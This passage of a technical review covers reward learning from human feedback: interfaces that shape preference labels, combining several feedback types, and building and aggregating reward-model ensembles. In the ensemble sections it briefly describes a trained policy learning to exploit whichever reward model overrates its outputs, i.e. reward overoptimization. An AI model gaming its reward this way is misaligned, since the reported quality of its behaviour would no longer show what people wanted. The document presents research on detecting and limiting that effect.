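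- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In a follow-up, they learned the rule in the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different point values.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of asking which path people preferred, the interface asked which had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

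The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers wanted them to follow.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
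| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the cause. Participants who had learned regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return, and they gave lower ratings to their own ability to apply the rule. Changing the question had no significant effect for regret, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret.

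The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the van ended up as well as the points it earned on the way. The wording had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted people's judgements towards regret.

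The researchers tested whether the new labels improved the learned reward by fitting reward functions to them and checking how often the best policy for each came close to the true optimum. In most cases, the new labels did better than the control group's by this measure, although the researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test. Training in partial return was an exception, since it raised agreement with the rule by more than 20 percentage points but produced learned rewards that performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. If every step earned one extra point, two paths of equal length would still differ by the same amount, so comparing them can't show whether the extra point is there. But the extra point can change the best policy, which may be to stay on the road collecting points instead of finishing.

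The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each condition. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

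A more basic objection is that these methods shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods don't change people's reward function, only how people turn it into choices. They add that no interface is neutral, since preference labels, like survey answers, depend on how researchers ask the question even when nobody intends to influence them. They also considered whether the interventions merely taught people the game's point values more thoroughly. If so, one group's choices should have fit both rules best, but no group's did.

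The experiments can't fully test the main reply, because the researchers taught participants their reward function. Annotators judging helpfulness or fairness have no such function to hold fixed, and may not even have a settled preference to protect. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite decades of behavioural research in which people gave answers without having a real opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. They argue that this is common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment.

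People trained in the van game rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 on average and with the partial-return rule at 4.2, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Training in partial return therefore led some people to give labels they didn't fully agree with. The untrained groups also matched regret more often than partial return, so changing the algorithm to assume regret would be another way to close the gap without changing how people judge.

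### From a new interface to a trained language model

Two studies from 2025 changed the interface and trained a language model on the resulting feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in two long answers, ticked reasons for each mark and then chose the better answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. The researchers treated each new version as preferred to the one before, so an answer with five disliked passages gave five pairs. They trained the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

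Four people then compared the different models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on the step-by-step rewrites was rated 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary comparisons and 1383 for the original. On this scale, a lead of 169 points means winning about 73% of the time. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Marking passages as well as choosing an answer took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for choosing alone.

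The larger number of pairs explains little of the gain. When the step-by-step pairs were cut from 1,303 to 277, to match the number of ordinary comparisons, the rating was still 1620. Pairing each original answer with its final rewrite gave 1612, while fixing only the first disliked passage gave 1525. The whole procedure worked better than ordinary comparisons, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that found and rewrote weak passages without human help, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the annotators' marks.

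*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on feedback from four interfaces, one model for each. At Apple, 21 professional designers judged web pages that a language model had written as code, spending ten and a half minutes with each interface. In one, they chose the better of two pages. In the others, they wrote comments on a page, drew boxes or points on it and attached comments to them, or edited it in design software. A language model applied the comments to the code, and the researchers treated the revised page as preferred to the original. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model.

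| Interface | Annotations collected | Researchers' agreement with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to drawings | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% |

In 405 blind comparisons, judges preferred the model trained on comments with drawings most often, followed by the one trained on direct edits. Written comments brought no clear improvement, and the model trained on ordinary choices came last, slightly below the untrained model, despite having by far the most data. Wu and colleagues conclude that drawings offered the best balance between quality and quantity, since designers could make almost three times as many drawings as edits in the same time. The judges were six members of the research team who had also supplied the agreement figures in the table, so the evidence would be stronger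 with outside judges.

In both studies, the new interface also changed which outputs the model learned from. An ordinary comparison shows two answers from the model, which may both have the same flaw, while in the new pairs one output is a deliberate repair of the other. Wu and colleagues had already filtered out the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two similar ones. The researchers agreed with the designers' choices 49.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The improvement in the trained models may therefore come from better pairs as much as from better judgments.

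## Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Wu and colleagues collected choices, comments, drawings and edits from designers, but they trained a separate reward model on each kind. To train one model on all of them, researchers need a rule that relates every kind of feedback to the same reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed such a rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), and much later work uses it.

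### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The annotator tends to pick options that lead to high reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the annotator could have chosen, including c. The *rationality parameter* β measures the annotator's reliability, as before. To apply the formula, researchers must specify the options and translate each one into behaviour. This translation is called *grounding*.

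In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula with β included. When someone corrects a robot arm by pushing it off its path, the options are all the pushes they could have made. Grounding turns each push into a complete path by bending the original one smoothly through the new position. If the only options are leaving the path alone, for a reward of 1, and two pushes with rewards of 2 and 3, the probability that the person chooses the best push at β = 1 is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 67%.

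Researchers can instead turn the correction into a comparison with the original path. This removes the other push as an option, so the probability in the example rises to 88%. It also extracts less information, because it ignores that the annotator passed over the other push. But the fuller version, which includes that push, relies on a set of options that nobody fully observes. If researchers include a push that the annotator could not make, the model will wrongly learn that it was a poor one.

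The same reasoning applies to less obvious signals. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen to have it stand still rather than carry out its plan, which suggests that the plan had a low reward.

To combine several types of feedback, Jeon and colleagues assume that each judgment depends only on the reward, not on the other judgments. The probability of all the judgments together is then the product of their separate probabilities. Each type has its own β, and a type with β = 0 has no influence.

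### What a wrong rationality value does

Many researchers set β to 1 for every type of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose an annotator accidentally chooses the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward, the probability of this choice is 27% if β is 1 but only about 1 in 22,000 if β is 10. If the assumed β is high, one mistake can practically rule out the true reward, and the software becomes confident in a wrong reward that fits the mistake. If the assumed β is too low, the software mostly stays less certain. When the annotator makes no mistakes, the true reward still fits the data as well as any other.

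A flexible reward model trained on one type of feedback can often compensate for a wrong β by rescaling all its scores, since only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. Rescaling can't correct a wrong ratio between the β values of two feedback types, because both types share the same reward scale.

In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking for feedback on four known rewards, five times each, then used the estimate to learn an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated annotator was very unreliable, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value. It also helped when the annotator was short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moments. It did not help when the annotator was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next, because such an annotator errs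 in a consistent direction and β only describes how random errors are.

The value of β also affects which type of feedback is worth requesting. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated annotator was reliable, but comparisons were better when the annotator was unreliable, even with the same β for both. An unreliable demonstrator picks from a huge set of behaviours, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a well-chosen comparison excludes those. In one test where comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, software that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated the reliability of comparisons and often asked for the wrong type. The advice to err on the low side when setting β therefore applies more to interpreting feedback than to choosing it.

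These results limit how widely a general ranking of feedback types can apply. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states such a ranking in a proposition that, when feedback is error-free, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations or corrections do.

Unlike demonstrations and corrections, comparisons can link behaviour from different starting points. But the proposition concerns complete sets of feedback, so it doesn't show which type reveals more when people make a limited number of fallible judgments.

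Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the software learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the software chose between the two types of feedback. But this kind of calibration requires people to pursue a reward that the researchers give them, which is possible in a grid world but much harder for a quality such as helpfulness.

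### Six simulated feedback types

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback on ten tasks: six in which simulated robots walk, run or swim, one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from expert policies. For each type, it produced 10,000 pieces of feedback per task, mostly on segments of up to 50 steps.

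| Feedback type | What the program did | How the reward model learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bins and scored each segment from 1 to 10 | Squared error between the rating and the segment's predicted total reward |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return and left out near-ties | Pairwise loss |
| Demonstration | Let expert policies act from a saved state and kept the best attempt | Pairwise loss, with the expert preferred to random behaviour |
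| Correction | Paired the expert's attempt with the original segment if it earned more | Pairwise loss, with the expert preferred to the original |
| Description | Grouped similar steps into clusters and gave each cluster its average true reward | Squared error between that average and the predicted reward |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the cluster with the higher average reward | Pairwise loss |

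Metz and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model. Other types of feedback often produced policies as good as those from comparisons, and sometimes better ones. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. On three tasks, policies from some types of feedback matched the expert policies. On others, such as the swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

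Descriptions succeeded largely because the feedback was simulated. The 10,000 segments contain about 500,000 steps, so each cluster covers roughly 50 similar steps, and the reward model learns their average true reward as a number. No other feedback type in the experiment reveals the true reward so directly. To provide the same feedback, a person would have to score thousands of combinations of joint positions, speeds and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in practice would be difficult.

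When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons lost less of their value than ratings and descriptions did. They caution that they drew the smaller datasets from the full one without recalculating the rating bins or clusters. Yuan and colleagues collected only 2,000 comparisons per task from crowdworkers, so the large simulated datasets may make the alternatives to comparisons look better than they would in a typical human study.

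To imitate human error, the program added random noise to the returns or rewards underlying the feedback. This moved ratings up or down and flipped some preferences, most often between segments of similar quality. For demonstrations, the program altered the recorded states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust to this noise. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying too heavily on tiny differences. The noise model leaves out slips such as clicking the wrong button, which can reverse an obvious preference as easily as a close one.

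Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of the policy's performance. For Ant, the correlation was high but the policies were disappointing. For a humanoid robot, the correlation was lower than for the other robots, but policies came close to expert performance. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a particularly low correlation, yet still worked well for training the humanoid. A reward that favours expert behaviour over random behaviour can improve a policy without matching the true reward at each step.

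### Averaging the six reward models

Metz and colleagues next combined the six reward models into an ensemble. To put the scores on a common scale, the software subtracts each model's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation. It then either averages the scores or gives more weight to models with lower estimated uncertainty. Each model is itself an ensemble with four members, and the second method weights its score by the inverse of the standard deviation among its members' scores.

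Suppose the comparison model scores a step at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correction model scores it at −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The plain average is 0.25. The weights 1/0.2 and 1/0.6 give the comparison model three times as much influence, so the weighted average is 0.625.

For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, combining feedback types worked clearly better than the average single type but only as well as the best one, though researchers might not know in advance which type is best. For Walker2d, a walking robot, the combination performed at or below the single-type average.

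Weighting by certainty didn't solve the problem, and Metz and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. An earlier trial on HalfCheetah suggests that a single weak model can make a combination much worse. Every pair of types that excluded corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either of its two types alone, and combinations of three also improved when corrections were left out. But the researchers identified corrections as the weak type by checking the policies against the true reward, and a team working with real people would need another way to identify it.

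### Inferring one reward jointly

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback earlier, during the reward model's training. It trains a single network to predict a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Each type of feedback has its own *likelihood*, a formula for how probable that feedback would be if a given reward were the true one.

For comparisons, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β. For demonstrations, the method treats each action as a choice among the available actions, based on the total reward each would eventually bring. For ratings, it learns the boundaries between categories, which don't have to be evenly spaced. The last type is a *stop*, in which a supervisor ends an attempt that is going badly. The probability of a stop at each step is 1 − e^(−λG), where G is the accumulated regret, with older mistakes counting less, and λ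 is the supervisor's strictness. If λG is 0.5, the probability is 39%.

Demonstrations and stops depend on future rewards, so a second network estimates those future rewards. The networks are trained to find rewards that make all the observed feedback probable. One penalty keeps the two networks consistent, and another discourages rewards that are far from a standard prior distribution.

Joint training addresses a basic weakness of averaging separate reward models. A single demonstration contains no information about most of a grid, but a reward model trained on it alone still scores those areas, and a plain average gives those scores the same weight as any others. In joint training, the demonstration barely constrains the reward in those areas, so other feedback can determine it. Joint training also puts all types of feedback on one scale from the start.

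Baur and colleagues present the method as removing the need to choose a weight for each type of feedback, but some of that choice remains because β and the other reliability values still affect how much each type counts. The method can in principle learn these values. The published objective also averages the likelihood terms within each type, whereas Bayes' rule would add them up over all observations. With this averaging, one demonstration could count as much as 64 comparisons.

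The table shows average policy scores from ten runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. In the main experiment, the combination received all the feedback that the single types received separately. In the grid worlds, this was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. In the equal-budget experiment, every method received 256 items of feedback in total for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and 64 for the other tasks.

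| Task | Best single type | All four, joint | All four, averaged | Best single type, equal budget | All four, joint, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 95.3 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | – | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
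| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 59.9 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

Joint inference beat averaging on all four tasks where Baur and colleagues compared them, often by a wide margin. On the grids, they report that it produced similar or better policies in about a thirtieth of the time taken by a standard method of Bayesian inference. They did not report comparing it with certainty-weighted averaging or carefully tuned weights, so it is unclear how much better it is than a good hand-weighted combination.

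In *MAVRL*'s table, combining feedback types beat using any single type on the three grids when all the feedback was available, but lost to demonstrations on LunarLander. With equal amounts of feedback, the combination had no clear advantage over the best single type on any task, and it did much worse on two of the grids. Much of its lead in the main experiment may therefore come from having more feedback. These results are more mixed than the researchers' plain-language summary, which says that combining feedback types reliably beat using any single type.

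Some pairs of feedback types did better. With equal budgets, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, well above any single type. So feedback types can complement one another, but splitting a small budget four ways can leave too little of each. The researchers found the best split and training settings by checking policies against the true reward, which isn't available when the feedback comes from people.

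Again, recovering the reward accurately did not guarantee a good policy. On the sparse grid, comparisons and ratings together recovered the true reward most accurately, but the resulting policy scored only 82.3. The policy learned from demonstrations and stops scored 100, even though they recovered the reward less accurately.

Baur and colleagues also tested the method with wrong assumptions about an annotator's reliability. On the cliff grid, the combination still scored 90.3 when the comparisons were almost random and the method treated them as reliable. Wrong assumptions about ratings or stops did not hurt performance. But when the method assumed β = 10 for demonstrations whose true value was 0.1, the score fell from 100 to 38.1. Ghosal and colleagues warn about this error, and having three other types of feedback did not correct it.

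### From simulated annotators to people

Simulations like these can show whether an algorithm works if people behave as the researchers assume. They are much weaker evidence about which type of feedback to collect, because the researchers decide how reliable each type is. Metz and colleagues applied comparable noise to all six types. If people are much better at comparing than at demonstrating, the ranking of feedback types could change, as it did when Ghosal and colleagues varied β.

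The simulations also derive every type of feedback from one fixed reward. Real annotators may apply different standards when they rate a clip, compare it with another or correct it. Combining the types could then help by balancing these biases, or it could mix judgments of different things. Neither Metz and colleagues nor Baur and colleagues tested this with people.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* includes a study of eight participants, in which policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones, although the two sets of ratings looked quite different. Participants used from 4 to 12 categories and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The learning method uses only the order of the categories, which probably makes it less sensitive to such differences than a squared-error loss. The study covered two simple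 robot tasks and a single feedback type, so it can't show whether combinations of feedback types are equally robust.

### Ratings and comparisons for language models

Metz and colleagues name language models as a direction for future work, and Baur and colleagues tested only grids and control tasks. The closest evidence for language models comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which paid annotators both rated and compared the same answers. They rated each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness, then chose the better answer in each pair, marked how much better it was and explained why. Removing unclear cases left 7,118 pairs.

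Ratings and preferences agreed closely but not completely. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. Wang and colleagues also found that converting ratings into comparisons produced relatively poor reward models. Different types of real feedback can therefore contain different information, as was assumed in the simulations.

The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench.

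| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| Written explanations and the final choice | 88.1% |

The best comparison model was trained with the loss for each pair multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators preferred the better answer. Many developers discard this information and may lose some accuracy as a result. Training on ratings and then on comparisons improved the result by 0.7 percentage points over ratings alone, but the gain disappeared when the second stage ignored the strength of preference. The combined model also learned from more annotations, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a second type of feedback is better than adding more of the same type.

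The starting model can matter more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that training on ratings beat training on comparisons by a large margin for many smaller language models, but the gap was much narrower for the stronger ones.

Written explanations lowered accuracy in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who suspect that judging two answers in writing is harder than scoring each one. The training method may also matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models that learn to write critiques through reinforcement learning. This failed when training started from an ordinary language model, so the researchers switched to one that reasons before it answers.

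Wang and colleagues trained a language model with their best combined reward model, which scored 94.1% after an extra adjustment. The language model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with one reinforcement learning algorithm but only to 58.6 with another, PPO. Both runs used the same reward model, so the difference comes from the training method. The scores don't measure how much combining ratings and comparisons contributed.

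## How reward-model ensembles are built and combined

Metz and colleagues built their ensemble from reward models that each learned from a different type of feedback. In most ensembles for language models, all the members learn from comparisons, often the same ones, so their differences must come from another source. Ideally, the members agree on ordinary outputs and disagree on unusual ones, where a single reward model might give a high score by mistake. An aggregation rule then combines their scores into the single number used in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

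### Where differences between members come from

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to change the random seed for fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues did with their five reward models. They trained all five on the full set of comparisons, because reward models trained on less data predict preferences less well. Gleave and Irving (2022) varied the data as well as the seed in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from about half the comparisons and any two members shared about a quarter of the full set.

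Researchers can also vary the training settings. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with different learning rates and rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also started some reward models from different checkpoints, which are versions of the language model saved at different points during its earlier fine-tuning on good answers.

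All these members still come from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement in their ensembles was only weakly related to actual errors, and suspected that the shared starting point was the cause. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

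These models differed in ways that their accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't show. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining gave higher scores to each other's top choices than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that they shared some errors. The models also disagreed increasingly during reinforcement learning, as the policy's outputs became less like the training data.

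Members from different model families can differ even more, since they have different architectures and pretraining data. Using existing models also avoids having to pretrain several new ones. But their scores are harder to compare, and some members may be much weaker than others. They may also suit the policy less well, as Malik and colleagues found with PPO.

### Rules for combining the scores

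Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt. They give answer A scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and answer B scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The first two models score B well below A, while the third scores it far above. The table shows the combined scores under five common rules, where μ is the mean of an answer's three scores, σ their standard deviation and σ² their variance.

| Rule | Combined score | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
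|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| Median | Middle score | 1.00 | 0.40 | A |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − σ | 0.92 | −0.08 | A |
| Mean minus variance penalty | μ − λσ², with λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | A |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For B, the distances are −1.0, −0.8 and 1.8, and their squares are 1.00, 0.64 and 3.24, which average 1.63. Subtracting half of that, 0.81, from B's mean score of 1.20 leaves 0.39.

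Under the mean, one member can decide the result, as the third does here. Coste and colleagues don't consider the mean a conservative rule, because a policy can learn to exploit whichever member overrates its outputs. The median is less sensitive to a single extreme score. B's median would still be 0.4 if the third member had given it 300.

Coste and colleagues use the term *worst-case optimization* for scoring an output by the lowest reward any ensemble member gives it. This rule has no setting to tune, and it protects against overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output. But a single member that underrates a good answer is enough to give it a low score, and adding members can never raise the score.

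The last two rules subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) subtract the standard deviation multiplied by an adjustable constant and call the result the lower confidence bound. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead and call their rule uncertainty-weighted optimization.

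The penalty weight, λ, can change the outcome. In the example, A wins only if λ is above about 0.12. At 0.1, which Coste and colleagues used in some PPO runs, B still scores higher, 1.04 to 1.00. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean and standard deviation double but the variance quadruples, so the same λ gives a relatively larger penalty.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) penalize the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores only relative to its average over earlier outputs. An output with typical disagreement therefore keeps its mean score, while one with unusually high disagreement loses points.

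Every conservative rule penalizes disagreement, which is not always right. If B is an excellent answer and the third member alone scores it correctly, the mean selects B but the other rules reject it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be too cautious with good outputs that differ only slightly from the training data.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Most of these rules need scores that are comparable between ensemble members, and Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can all shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss.

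Suppose the third member's scores in the example were 3 points lower, at −2.1 for A and 0.0 for B. This member would still prefer B by the same margin, and B's mean would still be 0.2 higher than A's. But these would now be the lowest scores for A and B, so the minimum would favour B instead of A. Both penalty rules would also switch to B, because the shift makes the members appear to disagree about A and agree about B. Raising the first member's scores by 3 instead would switch the median to B.

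Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the loss. For a pair of answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the loss becomes

−log P + η(r₁ + r₂)²

Here P is still the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, and η is a small positive number. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give the same P as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the first pair adds 9η to the loss and the second adds nothing. Training therefore pulls the scores for each prompt towards zero without favouring either answer. Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as whether a summary is factually consistent, don't need this term because the labels already fix the constant.

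The running normalization that Metz and colleagues used removes differences in scale and any offset that is the same for all prompts, but not offsets that vary between prompts.

Such constants can also make members appear to disagree more than they do. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) found large differences in the scores that ten reward models gave to the same preferred answers, with a median variance above 3.81 on every dataset tested (a standard deviation of almost 2 points). Part of this variance may come from arbitrary constants. The researchers also subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, which cancels out the constants, and measured the variance of that difference.

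Members can also differ in how confident their scores are. In a well-calibrated reward model, the higher-scoring answer wins as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the score gap. An overconfident model produces larger gaps than its accuracy justifies, so it has too much influence on the mean.

Zhai and colleagues measured calibration by sorting pairs into 15 groups by score difference and comparing the predicted probabilities with the actual accuracy in each group. Because their reward models used different scales, they first rescaled the differences so that the largest corresponded to 99% confidence. On a dataset of helpful answers, the calibration error (where zero is perfect) was 0.515 for a single reward model and 0.485 for their best five-member ensemble. The ensemble therefore removed only a small part of the error.

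### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of separate reward models multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. Fu and Xue (2026) measured this in *UMM-RM* with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters. One reward model took about 1 hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 outputs, while four took about 4 hours and 1,544 milliseconds. Memory can be an even tighter limit, because PPO already keeps several other models loaded. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with three separate reward models of 7 billion parameters each.

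Some designs need fewer parameters in total because the members share most of them. In the table, k is the number of members, M is the number of parameters in the language model that each reward model uses as its backbone, L is the number in a scoring layer, and A is the number in an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights.

| Design | Parameters needed for scoring | Passes through the backbone per output | Gives separate scores |
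|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | k | Yes |
| Shared backbone with several heads | M + kL | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA ensemble | M + kL + kA | k | Yes |
| Averaged weights or merged experts | M + L | 1 | No |

In a **shared-backbone ensemble**, each member has its own scoring layer, or *head*, but all members use the same internal representation of the output. In one ensemble in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the backbone has about a billion parameters, while each of the 20 heads has only 2,048 weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) says that ten reward models with separate parameters need about 90 gigabytes of storage, and describes a shared design that produces all ten scores in a single pass.

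Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a shared backbone with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. The shared version needed one pass through the training data, while each member of their ensemble of separate models needed three, so training the shared version took roughly a ninth of the computation.

The members differ only in their last layer, so if the backbone doesn't represent a factual error in an answer, no head can detect it. Zhang and colleagues warn that sharing the backbone may considerably reduce diversity. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that heads beyond a certain number add more noise than useful diversity, and suggest that three may be best.

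**LoRA ensembles.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small adapter for each layer, made of two narrow matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 (16.8 million) weights, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Each ensemble member has its own adapters and its own head, so members can process an output differently from the first layers on. But each member also needs its own pass through the backbone, so the design saves a lot of memory but much less computing time when scoring.

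Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not turn an ordinary language model into a good reward model, so they first trained the whole backbone with several heads on one set of preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on another. All members therefore share what the backbone learned in the first stage.

Zhai and colleagues found that members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. One half of every adapter starts at zero, so the members' backbones are identical when training begins. To make the members differ, the researchers stacked matching adapter matrices from all of them and added a loss term that favours a large *nuclear norm*, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. Different matrices raise this norm by adding new directions to the stack. The researchers divided the norm by the matrix's overall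 size so that training couldn't increase the result simply by making all the weights larger. They trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, although calculating the nuclear norm takes extra time.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, covers ensembles of heads and LoRA adapters as well as *Monte Carlo dropout*, which needs only one trained model. Monte Carlo dropout scores an output several times, randomly switching off different units just before the last layer, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. All the scores come from the same trained weights, so this spread can't reflect differences between training runs.

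Ramé and colleagues train several reward models separately, then average their weights instead of their scores. The result, which they call WARM, is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, though training it takes as much compute as training a full ensemble.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a useless model, but it works for WARM because fine-tuning changes the shared pretrained model only a little. Ramé and colleagues found that a weighted average of two fine-tuned reward models' parameters gave a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. This property, *linear mode connectivity*, doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch, so WARM can't use the more diverse reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues got from separate pretraining. WARM also gives only one score, so it can't be used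 to take a median or minimum, or to penalize disagreement.

When ensemble members are similar, averaging their weights gives nearly the same results as averaging their scores, but the two methods differ more when some labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p if the scores are averaged and to p² if the weights are averaged. For example, a feature that 90% of runs learn has 4.5 times the influence of one that 20% learn under score averaging, and about 20 times under weight averaging.

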